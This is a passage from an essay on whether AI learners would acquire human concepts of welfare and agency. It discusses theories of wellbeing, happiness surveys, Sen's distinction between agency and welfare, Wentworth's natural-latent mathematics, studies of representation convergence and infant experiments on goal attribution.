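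Parfit ended with a possible compromise, in which each side had found only part of what makes a life good. Perhaps knowledge, love and rational activity are good for a person only if the person also wants and enjoys them, and pleasure in most other things is worth little.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories give different verdicts on lives like these, judged only on the facts described.

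| Case | Hedonism | Desires about one's own life | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contented wife whose husband is secretly unfaithful | Going well | Going badly, if she wants him to be faithful | Going badly, because he deceives her |
| A poor, ill and overworked man who has learnt to be satisfied | Going well | Going well, if only his actual desires count | Going badly |
| A composer who finishes her life's work but is miserable | Going badly | Going well, if the work mattered most to her | Mixed |
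| A mathematician who enjoys counting grass and wants nothing else | Going well | Going well | Going badly |

The wife's case illustrates much the same point as the experience machine, without any science fiction. Weijers (2017) describes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's version, in which two businessmen die believing that they had loving families, good businesses and the respect of their communities, but only one of them was right. Their lives felt identical from the inside, so a hedonist has to say that they went equally well. Most people would prefer to be the man who was right, and Nozick adds that we wouldn't wish the other life on our children. The household assistant might face this issue if it learns that the men at the chess club have been letting the old man win. Hedonism gives it a reason to keep quiet, while a desire theory gives it a reason to tell him if he wants to play real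 games.

The poor man in the table comes from Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*. Religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made him content with a life of deprivation, and Sen doesn't believe he is doing well just because he feels satisfied. Defining welfare as satisfied desire instead of pleasure doesn't help much, because people who expect disappointment stop wanting things. Philosophers call desires that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. Someone who wants little and gets it may have a larger share of their desires satisfied than a confident person who wants a lot.

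An assistant that learns from requests would be especially prone to this error. If the old man stopped asking to go to the coast because nobody had time to drive him, the record of his requests would make it look as if he had few unmet wishes. Sen distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. Someone can sensibly say, "I still value it, but I've learnt to be happy without it." The assistant could therefore learn something by asking what he would do if getting there were no trouble, although after enough disappointments he might not answer that hopefully either.

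Sen is equally doubtful about inferring welfare from choices. People choose things for their football team, their country or their great-aunt, and the effect on their own welfare may be incidental. They also make choices that defeat their own purposes. Sotala describes a test in which young children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will get the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two. A learner that treated every choice as evidence of what someone wants would infer that these children want fewer treats.

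### What happiness surveys measure

Even if happiness is only a state of mind, people who study it disagree about which state it is. Haybron describes hedonist accounts, on which happiness is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, and emotional-state accounts, on which it is closer to the opposite of depression or anxiety. On a third account, it is satisfaction with one's life as a whole. Someone who keeps her days pleasant by staying busy, but breaks down in tears whenever she stops, may be happy on the hedonist account but not on the emotional-state account. An artist in constant distress who wholeheartedly approves of her life is happy only on the third account.

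These differences affect survey results. Haybron reports a 2010 study that used what its researchers described as the first representative sample of the world's population. Household income had a correlation of 0.44 with how people rated their lives, but only 0.17 with positive feelings and −0.09 with negative ones. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) Squaring these correlations shows that income statistically accounts for about 19% of the variation in life ratings, 3% in positive feelings and less than 1% in negative feelings.

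Noise could explain part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.17, because an unreliable question weakens any correlation. But for noise to explain all of it, the question about positive feelings would have to be only about a seventh as reliable as the one about people's lives. The two questions more likely measure different things. A government that wanted to know whether economic growth makes people happier would find fairly encouraging evidence in life ratings and much weaker evidence in feelings.

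Choosing which question to ask people about their lives partly means taking a side in the dispute about welfare. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues that life satisfaction theories are a form of desire theory, because people judge their lives as a whole against what they want from them. If so, a model trained on life ratings would move towards a desire theory and one trained on reports of mood towards hedonism, even if their builders called both targets "happiness".

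Life ratings also depend on what people decide counts as good enough. In Haybron's example, a cancer patient becomes more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis because he now puts more weight on gratitude. He may still think he is worse off than before, and he needn't be mistaken in either judgement. An assistant that measured only satisfaction would record that his life had improved.

The economists Bond and Lang argued in 2019 that rescaling survey answers can reverse the ranking of groups by average happiness. Suppose everyone in one village says they are "fairly happy", while in a second village 60% say "very happy" and 40% say "not happy". If "not happy" is scored as 0, "fairly happy" as 0.5 and "very happy" as 1, the first village averages 0.5 and the second 0.6. But the survey establishes only the order of the three answers. If "fairly happy" is worth more than 0.6, the first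 village has the higher average.

One reply is that many rankings are less fragile. If 90% of the second village had said "very happy", the order would change only if "fairly happy" were worth more than 0.9, which would require people to use the scale very unevenly. Researchers can also compare medians, since the middle person in the second village is "very happy" however the answers are scored. But a median doesn't show how badly off the unhappy 40% are, which may be what a policymaker most needs to know. If one group gives at least as many high answers as the other at every cut-off, and each answer stands for a single level of happiness, no rescaling that keeps the answers in order can rank that group below the other.

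Survey answers are still informative, since self-reports correlate with friends' reports, smiling, health and longevity. Haybron compares them to cheap thermometers, which could all read ten degrees too high and still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. An assistant looking after one man can't average away the errors in his answers, as a researcher with thousands of respondents can, but it can compare them with his answers from last month, as long as he hasn't changed how he uses the scale.

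### One concept with many measures?

Perhaps these theories and surveys compete only because people assume that "wellbeing" always means the same thing. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that its meaning varies with the context. Suppose a doctor examines the old man six weeks after his fall and says he is doing well, meaning that he can climb the stairs again. That evening his daughter tells a friend that he is doing badly, because he has stopped seeing anyone. On Alexandrova's view both can be right, and neither has to be describing part of a single quantity called his welfare.

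The usual reply is that one concept can have many measures. Doctors measure health by blood pressure, weight and lung capacity, and they mean the same thing by "health" each time. Likewise, the doctor and the daughter may each have noticed something that bears on how well his life is going overall. If the daughter heard the doctor's verdict, she might answer, "Yes, but he isn't really doing well", which would be odd if they were talking about different subjects.

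Crisp discusses a related challenge from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who doubted that any theory could explain how to compare the different goods in a life, because so much depends on context. Crisp answers that people make such comparisons all the time, such as when they weigh a well-paid job against living far from friends and family. This is a good reason to think people have an overall concept of welfare, but it doesn't show that they all weigh its parts the same way, or that one person weighs them the same way from one decision to the next.

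Variabilism is a middle position on which different theories of welfare are true of different individuals, though most philosophers assume that one theory covers everyone. For example, pleasure may be most of what matters for an infant, while an adult's welfare also depends on their plans. If variabilism is right, an assistant might need to use a different standard as the old man's dementia progressed, and somebody would have to decide when to switch.

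Contextualism would make little difference to a model that only has to understand people, because language models already handle words whose meaning depends on who is speaking. It would matter more to someone looking for a representation of welfare to use as a target. A probe trained on medical notes might find a direction for "recovering well" that researchers could easily mistake for welfare in general. They could make the same mistake even if there is one concept of welfare, since the notes would cover only part of it.

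### Welfare and agency come apart

Every Thursday the old man visits a former colleague in a nursing home. The colleague no longer recognises him, and the old man comes home feeling low and sleeps badly. He keeps going because he promised he would. He knows that if he stopped, he would feel guilty for a week or so and then feel better than he does now. He isn't being irrational, because he cares more about keeping his word than about sleeping well.

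In Sen's terms, the visits are an agency achievement that reduces his wellbeing. Agency achievement is a person's success in whatever they are trying to do, whether or not it is good for them. Sen's example is someone who fights successfully for a cause and perhaps dies for it. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen treats wellbeing and agency as two ways of seeing a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other.

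Sen distinguishes sympathy, where relieving another person's misery makes the helper better off too, from commitment, where the helper acts despite a net loss. If the old man enjoyed cheering up his colleague, an assistant concerned with his welfare and one concerned with his agency would both book the taxi. But he is making the trip out of commitment, so the assistant concerned with his welfare has a reason to suggest that he stay at home.

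The simplest desire theory has trouble describing this case. If welfare is getting whatever one most wants, and he most wants to keep his promise, then keeping it is best for him and he sacrifices nothing. Counting only desires about his own life may not help, because "I want to be a man who keeps his word" looks like one of those desires. Heathwood argues that desire theories can make room for self-sacrifice. Anyone building an AI system on a desire theory would need to know how, because otherwise a system trained to promote the old man's "welfare" would in practice promote his agency.

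Some list theories also narrow the gap. If moral goodness is on the list, as Parfit suggested it might be, the visits are partly good for the old man even though they make him miserable. The gap is widest under hedonism, which counts only his low evenings and bad nights.

Merging the two can go too far. Pettit (2001) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection that Sen has an "athletic" picture of people, in which they live well only through their own choices and efforts. Pettit thinks the criticism would be damaging if it were accurate. If the old man's daughter cooks him a hot dinner without asking, the dinner is good for him even though he did nothing to get it. A measure that counted only the dinners he arranged himself would measure something other than his welfare.

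### Does one concept depend on the other?

On desire theories, judging how well a person's life is going requires knowing what they want. A learner using such a theory would need to represent the person as an agent with goals before it could represent their welfare, and any mistake about the goals would carry over into its representation of their welfare. Some mistakes are likely, because behaviour never shows exactly which goal someone has.

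Under hedonism, welfare seems to require only a subject of experience. A man who can no longer make plans or choices can still enjoy listening to music in bed. An assistant might detect his enjoyment from his breathing and expression without attributing any goal to him. Parfit's version requires slightly more, because it defines a pleasant experience as one that the person wants while having it. But wanting the music to continue is far less than having the power to run one's own life. Philosophers divide in the same way over which things can have welfare. Some require the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, while others think a minimal kind of agency is enough, so they may disagree about digital minds.

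On an objective-list theory, agency can be part of welfare. Crisp mentions that a list might include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Nozick objected to the experience machine partly because the person inside it seems to make no free choices. Raibley goes further and connects welfare with "agential flourishing", which depends on a person's own values, and distinguishes it from happiness. If any of these views is right, a system that protected the old man's agency would also protect some of his welfare, and a system that tried to promote his welfare while ignoring his agency would have the wrong concept of welfare.

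Defining welfare in terms of agency doesn't determine which concept a system learns first. Small children recognise that someone is hurt long before they can explain what a goal is. A network could likewise learn the signs of distress early, and its concept of welfare might then be little more than "not in distress" until it learnt what people want.

Agency, in the sense of effective power, also depends on judgements about what is good for people. Sen calls the things a person manages to do or be their "functionings", and the ability to achieve them their "capabilities". The list of possible functionings may be infinite, and Sen accepts that picking out the ones that matter is already an evaluation. The old man can choose among forty kinds of toothpaste but can no longer visit his brother, and anyone who thinks he has lost power has decided that seeing his brother matters more than the choice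 of toothpaste. Builders who choose agency to avoid arguing about the good life will therefore still face some of that argument when they decide which powers to protect. They could let the old man decide how much each functioning matters, as Sen's idea of self-evaluation suggests, but his judgement may have adapted to what he thinks he can have.

### Acting without a settled theory

An assistant doesn't need to know which theory of welfare is true if they all support the same action. Mending the old man's heating makes him more comfortable, gives him something he wants and protects his health, so it isn't a loss under any theory in the table.

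Sen formalizes this kind of reasoning. One life is better than another if it has more of one valuable thing and no less of anything else that matters, and we can judge this without deciding how much each thing counts. The resulting ranking is only partial, since many choices involve a gain in one respect and a loss in another. Setting rough limits on how much each thing counts can extend the ranking to some of these cases.

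Suppose only comfort and independence matter, and comfort deserves a weight *w* between 40% and 70%, with the rest going to independence. A stairlift that adds 2 units of comfort and removes 1 unit of independence changes the total by 2*w* − (1 − *w*), or 3*w* − 1. This is positive for every weight in the range, so the stairlift is an improvement. Moving his bed downstairs might add 1 unit of comfort and remove 1 unit of independence, for a change of 2*w* − 1. This is negative at 40% and positive at 70%. The assistant can't tell whether the move would be good for him, so it has a reason to ask him rather than choose a weight itself.

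How often the theories agree depends on the options available. Parfit didn't think it was enough for a theory to be right about actual cases if it was wrong about imaginary ones. A household assistant could usually rely on such a theory, because it would rarely have to decide whether to put someone in a tank with electrodes or give them a free supply of an addictive drug. But a more capable system might be able to create such options, and it would then have to act in cases where the theories disagree.

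## Would different learners converge on agency, on welfare, or on both?

Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, but a household AI assistant might still learn a workable concept of it, as children learn what trees are without studying botany. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that people, neural networks and other learners pick up many of the same concepts in this way. If agency or welfare is one of these concepts, the assistant should learn it without being given a definition, and its version should roughly match ours.

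Understanding agency was one reason for developing the theory of natural abstractions. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, describes a plan to understand agency through them and discusses agency in bacteria and financial markets.

### What matters at a distance

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes abstractions as summaries of the information that is relevant far away. A neighbour looking at the old man's oak from across the road can see a large tree in leaf, but she learns nothing about the positions of its molecules because the random motion of the air in between obscures that information. The molecules do affect her in principle, as a butterfly's wingbeat can shift the path of a hurricane, but she couldn't use that effect without tracking all the other molecules involved.

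A learner with limited memory does well to keep a summary and drop the details. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) explain in *Natural Abstractions* why different learners should keep roughly the same summary. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction but not how each hair moves, because the tiny effects of those movements fade before they reach the mouse. They would also fade before reaching a dog or a robot, whatever its goals.

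The old man also affects people at a distance. His daughter in another town can't tell whether a particular neuron in his head fired, but she will notice whether he plans to come for Christmas and whether he is ill. A good summary of him would probably include both his goals and his health.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put this idea into mathematics. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two parts of a system, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a latent Λ. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

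Mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂), for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂

Mediation means that the parts are independent once we know the latent. Redundancy means that we can work out the latent from either part alone.

Suppose we flip a bent coin 2,000 times without knowing how bent it is. Let *X*₁ be the first 1,000 flips and *X*₂ the rest. A lot of heads in the first batch makes us expect more heads in the second. But if we already know the coin's bias, meaning its long-run share of heads, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. If the first batch has 620 heads, we can estimate the bias as 0.62, give or take 0.015. The second batch will give nearly the same estimate, so the bias also approximately satisfies redundancy.

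Other summaries of the flips fail one condition or the other. A complete list of all 2,000 results satisfies mediation, since it leaves nothing to predict, but it fails redundancy, because we can't work out the exact order of heads and tails in the second batch from the first. The fact that most flips came up heads satisfies redundancy, because we can usually learn it from either batch, but it fails mediation. The coin could land heads 55% of the time or 95% of the time, so the first batch would still help us predict the second.

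The size of the parts matters a good deal. Suppose every coin bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. If each part were a single flip, seeing one head would raise the chance of another only from 1/2 to 2/3, leaving 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the other flip (a fair coin toss has one bit). With batches of 1,000 flips, Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, mostly from coins with a bias close to one half. Weak pieces of evidence can therefore make a latent natural if each part contains enough of them.

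### Translating between learners

Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to prove when one learner can count on finding its concept inside another learner's model. Suppose the old man's daughter and the assistant make the same predictions about how he will spend his mornings and his evenings, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Then the daughter can be sure that her latent is a function of the assistant's, whichever one it uses, if and only if hers is natural.

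Mornings and evenings are independent given the assistant's latent, so that latent must contain any information they share. This includes the daughter's latent, because she can recover it from the mornings alone or the evenings alone. Her latent must satisfy redundancy for this to hold whatever latent the assistant uses. The assistant could use the full record of the mornings, which trivially satisfies mediation, and her latent would then be a function of the assistant's only if she could recover it from the mornings. The same argument applies to the evenings.

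The result also holds approximately. If the errors in mediation and redundancy are ε₁ and ε₂ bits, the second latent determines the first to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In the coin example, these errors are 0 and 0.058 bits, so the bias determines which side came up more often in a batch to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem assumes that the two learners make the same predictions, divide the world into the same parts and fully explain how those parts are related. It doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists, and for many systems none does. It also doesn't prove that learners will represent a natural latent when there is one, though Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the link between the parts, so a system that can pass along only a little information should favour it. A system that has to cope with missing inputs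 should favour it too, because it can get the same information from several places.

### Do goals pass the test?

Suppose the assistant starts out thinking the old man is equally likely to care or not care about chess. If he cares, he goes to the club on 90% of Tuesdays. If he doesn't, he goes on 10% of them, to see his friends. Watching him for either the first ten Tuesdays or the next ten alone would leave the assistant, on average, with less than 0.003 bits of uncertainty about whether he cares. In this simple model, once the assistant knows whether he cares, his attendance on one Tuesday doesn't help it predict his attendance on the next. His interest in chess is therefore nearly a natural latent.

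Real goals also link different kinds of behaviour. The old man turns down a dentist's appointment on a Tuesday, reads the chess column and buys batteries for his chess clock. Someone who had seen only the first two could have guessed the third.

His beliefs and abilities also link his actions. If his hip is bad for a month, he will miss chess, skip the shops and stay out of the garden, and these absences will be correlated even for an observer who knows exactly what he wants. To satisfy mediation, the summary must therefore include his beliefs and abilities as well as his goals. This gives a learner some reason to represent his effective power, or at least the limits on it that affect his behaviour.

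Powers he never uses are different. Whether he could still get to the coast depends on the bus timetable, his savings and the condition of his hip, and none of these can be worked out from the other two. A single cause such as dementia may reduce many of his powers at once, and a learner would have good reason to represent that cause. Otherwise his overall power is a total of loosely related facts, and the theory gives no particular reason to expect learners to keep the total.

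### Does welfare pass?

Welfare would have to link the old man's reports, choices, health and physiology the way his interest in chess links his Tuesdays. The standard measures of wellbeing are only weakly correlated with one another, so they seem to offer little redundancy. Suppose two measures correlate at 0.25, only because of one underlying factor. In a simple linear model, that correlation is the product of their correlations with the factor. If the measures are equally good, each correlates with the factor at 0.5 and accounts for only a quarter of the factor's variation.

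Pooling helps here as it did with the coin. The total of twenty such measures would correlate at 0.87 with the total of another twenty, so either set would give a fair estimate of the factor. Weak correlations don't by themselves prevent welfare from being a natural latent.

Mediation is a bigger problem. The old man's bad hip lowers his mood, but it also directly keeps him at home, however well the rest of his life is going. How satisfied he says he is depends partly on what he expects from life at 84. A learner trying to predict him would therefore do better with several variables, such as his mood, health and standards, than with a single welfare variable. His mood looks like a good candidate for a natural latent, since his face, voice, appetite and sleep all give evidence of it.

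If hedonism is true, welfare is a running total of something that learners have good reason to represent. The other theories make welfare harder to find. They can count the contented wife with the secretly unfaithful husband as doing badly, but his affair doesn't affect her reports, choices or health, so no measurements of her would reveal the affair. A learner could still work out her welfare by combining what she wants with what her husband is doing. But it might represent both facts well and never combine them, because it doesn't need to do so to predict her behaviour.

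### Messy values and different cultures

*Alignment By Default* argues that human values could be a natural category for an unrelated learner, even though they are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth compares them to trees, which are "a complicated pile of organic spaghetti code" too, yet learners have no trouble with the concept of a tree. A thing can be very complicated inside while its effects on the rest of the world are easy to summarise.

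This is a good answer to the objection from messiness, but it shows only that human values could be a natural abstraction. Differences between cultures are harder to answer. If human values were a natural abstraction, we would expect people in different societies to converge on the same ones, and in many ways they haven't. Wentworth has said this is the main kind of argument that makes him doubt that human values are a natural abstraction. He has also said that his 70% estimate was about the things people care about. He later raised it to at least 85% but remained less certain about values themselves.

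People who disagree about how much liberty matters compared with safety still share the concept of liberty, or they couldn't have the argument. A concept's absence from a culture also isn't strong evidence that the concept is hard to learn. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but would learn it quickly.

Agency seems to be one of the things people care about. Welfare is partly one of those things and partly a judgement about how much each of them counts, and different cultures could care about all the same things but weigh them differently. However, a measure of someone's overall power also needs weights.

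### Gaps in the theory

Chan and colleagues criticised the theory in 2023 on several grounds, and Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper answers only some of them. One criticism was that the theorems described what happens at infinite distances. A theory about infinite distances would discard most of the concepts people use, such as the speed of a spinning gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorems avoid this problem because they apply to finite parts and allow for errors.

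Another objection is that the answer depends on how the observer divides up the system. For example, two particles on a line might always be on the same side of zero. If a physicist describes them by their two positions, the information about which side they are on is redundant, because either position is enough to tell. The physicist could equally well describe them by their midpoint and the gap between them, but then only the midpoint shows the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replies that physical influences are local, which makes some ways of dividing up the world much more sensible than others. Chan and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since physicists often use midpoints.

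For people, the natural latent depends heavily on the choice of parts. If the parts are the old man's reports, his choices and his health, welfare has to link three quite different kinds of evidence. If the parts are this month and next month, almost every lasting fact about him is redundant, so the natural latent is all of those facts together, including his goals, his usual mood and his height.

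The theorems do not determine how to divide such a bundle into concepts. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is its speed plus twice its temperature. Wentworth expects learners to settle on a small set of separate concepts instead of arbitrary mixtures, but Chan and colleagues point out that no theorem shows this. A learner could have all the information about the old man's goals and mood without a separate variable for either.

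Even a separate variable may be unreadable. In information theory, a scrambled message contains the same information as the original, even if no computer could unscramble it in practice. The assistant's model could therefore contain the daughter's concept in the theorem's sense without anyone being able to extract it. Chan and colleagues argue that a complete theory has to cover how learners encode their concepts, because people can't use a concept for alignment unless they can find it.

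They also raise a doubt about agency. It may well be a natural abstraction, but it seems closer to a mathematical concept than to "tree", and the theory was built for physical things. They suggest that a mathematical concept can become useful for describing the physical world if it has enough instances there, as the Fibonacci sequence does. Agency has plenty of instances, and many of them, like the old man and his cat, are very hard to predict without treating them as agents. So this doubt seems less serious for recognising agents than for measuring power.

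### Natural or merely convergent?

Learners could also agree for reasons that have less to do with the world. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately because both have to swim fast through water. The shape also depends on having a spine, so squid look quite different even though they hunt in the same seas. Learners may likewise share a concept because their data, tasks and designs are similar, and stop sharing it when one of these changes.

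The essay predicts that aliens would share our concepts of arithmetic and causes. If they also lived at roughly our scale and in similar surroundings, they would probably have categories resembling tools, paths and agents. The essay predicts that they would share "smiles" and "promises" only if they studied Earth or trained on human data. Welfare is not among these examples, but many of the cues people use to judge it, such as smiles, are more specific to Earth.

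Language models train on human data, so for present systems this difference may not matter much unless the agreement is shallow. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about which photographs show apples, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make a classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster. The essay describes an experiment in which Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. An attacker had to make an elephant green and add spikes before these classifiers labeled it a dinosaur. The human-like concept was available in the data, but classifiers learned it only with the right design.

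The essay applies the same worry to "good". A model's concept of goodness might match ours in nearly every ordinary case but differ from it under strong optimisation. In a comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a defender of natural abstractions objects that the important pressures are nearly universal, because every learner needs to predict well without wasting time or memory. Even so, the defender guesses that "good", as humans understand it, is not a natural abstraction. The defender allows that it could be one for a learner whose job is to predict humans, which is a household assistant's job.

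### Do networks converge in practice?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that modern networks largely share their internal representations. Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. They hypothesized that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some train on text and others on images.

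To test it, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as closest to that image's caption. They counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten images. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. They also reported an increase in broader measures, which compare the similarities between all pairs of items instead of only the nearest ones.

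Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend was an artefact. Models with longer lists of activations score higher on the broad measures even when the data are unrelated. Deeper models also score higher because they have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its score on one broad measure fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

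*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. The average overlap in that original setting was 0.135, or between one and two matches out of ten. It fell to 0.008 when the search covered 15 million items. With that many items, a vision model given a photograph of a car might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The models still agreed on broad categories, and pairs of models of the same type kept agreeing as the collection grew. But stronger language models and richer captions did not produce agreement on the details.

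Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. The ten nearest items among 15 million are far closer together than the ten nearest among 1,024, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from testing at a finer scale. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction, so they regard broad convergence as an open question.

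*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that networks converge on which items are related, both among neighbours and across the whole collection. Part of its evidence comes from the shortest set of links that joins all the items. According to Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the links that two models share in this test join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test adds less than it appears to.

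None of these studies measured agency or welfare, but the difference between broad categories and fine detail is relevant to both. "This is an agent" places something in a broad category, while "he has more control over his life than he did last year" and "he is doing better than his brother" are judgements of degree within a category. The evidence for convergence is weaker for judgements of degree, mainly when vision models are compared with language models. Two language models may agree more closely.

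Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared what people and 21 language models associate with abstract concepts. The models resembled one another but differed systematically from the people, and they matched human answers far less closely than people match each other. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), which used brain data from seven people, found that concrete properties overlapped with the representations of an older language model, Llama 2-7B, more than abstract ones did. Words for emotions may be easier, since *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that largely the same features of a model predict how well it matches people on 213 emotion words and on concrete concepts.

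Models can even converge on mistakes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Their representations were more alike on problems they all failed (0.897, where 1 means identical) than on problems they all solved (0.830). If several assistants agreed about how well the old man was doing, that would be weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent doctors.

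One explanation is that models converge on their data more than on reality. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts that representations converge but argues that they converge on a statistic about which things occur together in the data. *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* similarly describes what they converge on as the human-scale world filtered through human instruments and theories. Human writing contains a great deal about who is happy and why, so models have ample opportunity to learn how people talk about welfare, but they would also learn people's habit of judging it by income, smiles and good manners.

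### What to expect for each concept

The theory most clearly supports convergence on the category of agents and on individual agents' goals. Both help a learner predict behaviour in many situations, so learners with quite different data should find them useful. A person's mood comes next, at least for learners that deal with people or animals. The theory gives much less reason to expect a single variable for overall welfare, because facts about the world don't determine how to weigh mood, health and the satisfaction of desires against one another. It gives only slightly more reason to expect one for overall power.

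The prediction about agents deserves moderate confidence because it doesn't depend much on how the observer divides up the evidence, and it fits experimental findings about broad categories. The prediction about welfare is less certain. A learner trained on human writing could come to represent welfare even if it isn't a natural latent, because people constantly mention it and the learner has to predict what they will write. This might give every language model a similar concept of welfare, but that concept would depend on the training data, and a system that later learned mostly from its own experience might not keep it.

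## Do human minds and languages agree more on agency than on happiness?

People are the best-studied set of separate learners. They grow up with different languages and customs, and they learn most of their concepts from examples, as a household AI assistant would. If nearly all of them end up with the same concept, the world probably makes that concept easy to learn. But they might also agree because they have similar brains and bodies, or because their ancestors borrowed ideas from one another.

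### Triangles with goals

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to watch it and write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things. Most saw people, such as two men fighting over a woman, and two saw birds. The exception wrote almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she eventually called the large triangle "he".

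The researchers told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and these students agreed on many details. For example, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house to get away from the fight. They also agreed about one feeling that followed from a goal, with 34 saying the large triangle broke the house because it was angry that the others had escaped. Only eight said the small triangle and the disc were happy after shutting the large triangle in, but the researchers had asked what the pair did, not how they felt.

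Small differences in movement can make people see shapes as agents. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two nearly identical animations of a red circle moving towards a green one. Viewers see a collision if the green circle moves when the red one hits it, but a chase if it moves just before.

People can agree about which things are agents and still be wrong. Triangles don't have goals, so 33 of the first 34 students were mistaken, and people make similar mistakes about storms. They also talk about clocks and cars as having "a mind of their own", though Theriault and Young (2014) point out that someone can talk this way while knowing that real minds may need a brain.

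But the students' descriptions were useful even if nobody took them literally. Heider and Simmel used words like "chases" to summarise the film because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. Dennett gave the same reason for attributing goals. Describing objects as if they had goals would still cause trouble for an assistant that had to decide whose agency to protect, since it might attribute wishes to a vacuum cleaner.

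### What babies expect

Adults could have learnt to see agents in moving shapes by watching cartoons, so psychologists also test babies. They time how long a baby looks at each scene in a film, assuming that babies look longer at things they didn't expect.

The psychologist Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Infants as young as six months looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the other place for the same toy. They had apparently linked the hand to the toy rather than to the location. But Csibra notes in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003) that this doesn't show the infants understood the reach as a means of getting the toy.

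Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, devised a stricter test. Twelve-month-olds watched a ball jump over a barrier to reach another ball. The researchers then removed the barrier and showed the infants two scenes. In one, the ball made the same jump, which now served no purpose. In the other, it took a straight path the infants hadn't seen before. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, as if they had expected the ball to take the shortest route to its goal. Infants didn't look longer at the jump if the barrier had stood behind the ball from the start, where it never blocked the way. A later study found the same results at nine months.

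These infants seem to apply something close to Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts. Csibra argues that they could do this without attributing beliefs or desires to the ball, only by relating what it does to its surroundings and to where it ends up. This makes the concept easier to learn, but also simpler than the one an assistant would need to protect a person's power to pursue what they care about.

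Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Some studies tested expectations about agents, and others tested expectations about objects, such as that they fall without support. On average, infants looked about 25% longer at the unexpected event. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, or between 0.17 and 0.23 after corrections for possible unpublished studies. This is small but unlikely to be noise from small samples, which critics have long suspected of explaining such results.

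Kunin and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between agents and objects. If babies are about as ready to expect efficient action as they are to expect things to fall, the concept of a goal must be fairly easy for humans. But the study compared goals with physics, not feelings, so it can't show that goals are easier to learn about than happiness.

Results have been much worse when researchers measured expectations by tracking where infants looked before an action was complete. An earlier study had reported that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy a hand usually took, even after the toys had changed places. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, couldn't reproduce this in two laboratories. They ran five experiments with 144 infants, gradually changing the actor from a cartoon fish to a human hand, and then a further study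 that included 11-month-olds. In every experiment the infants looked along the old path, not towards the old goal.

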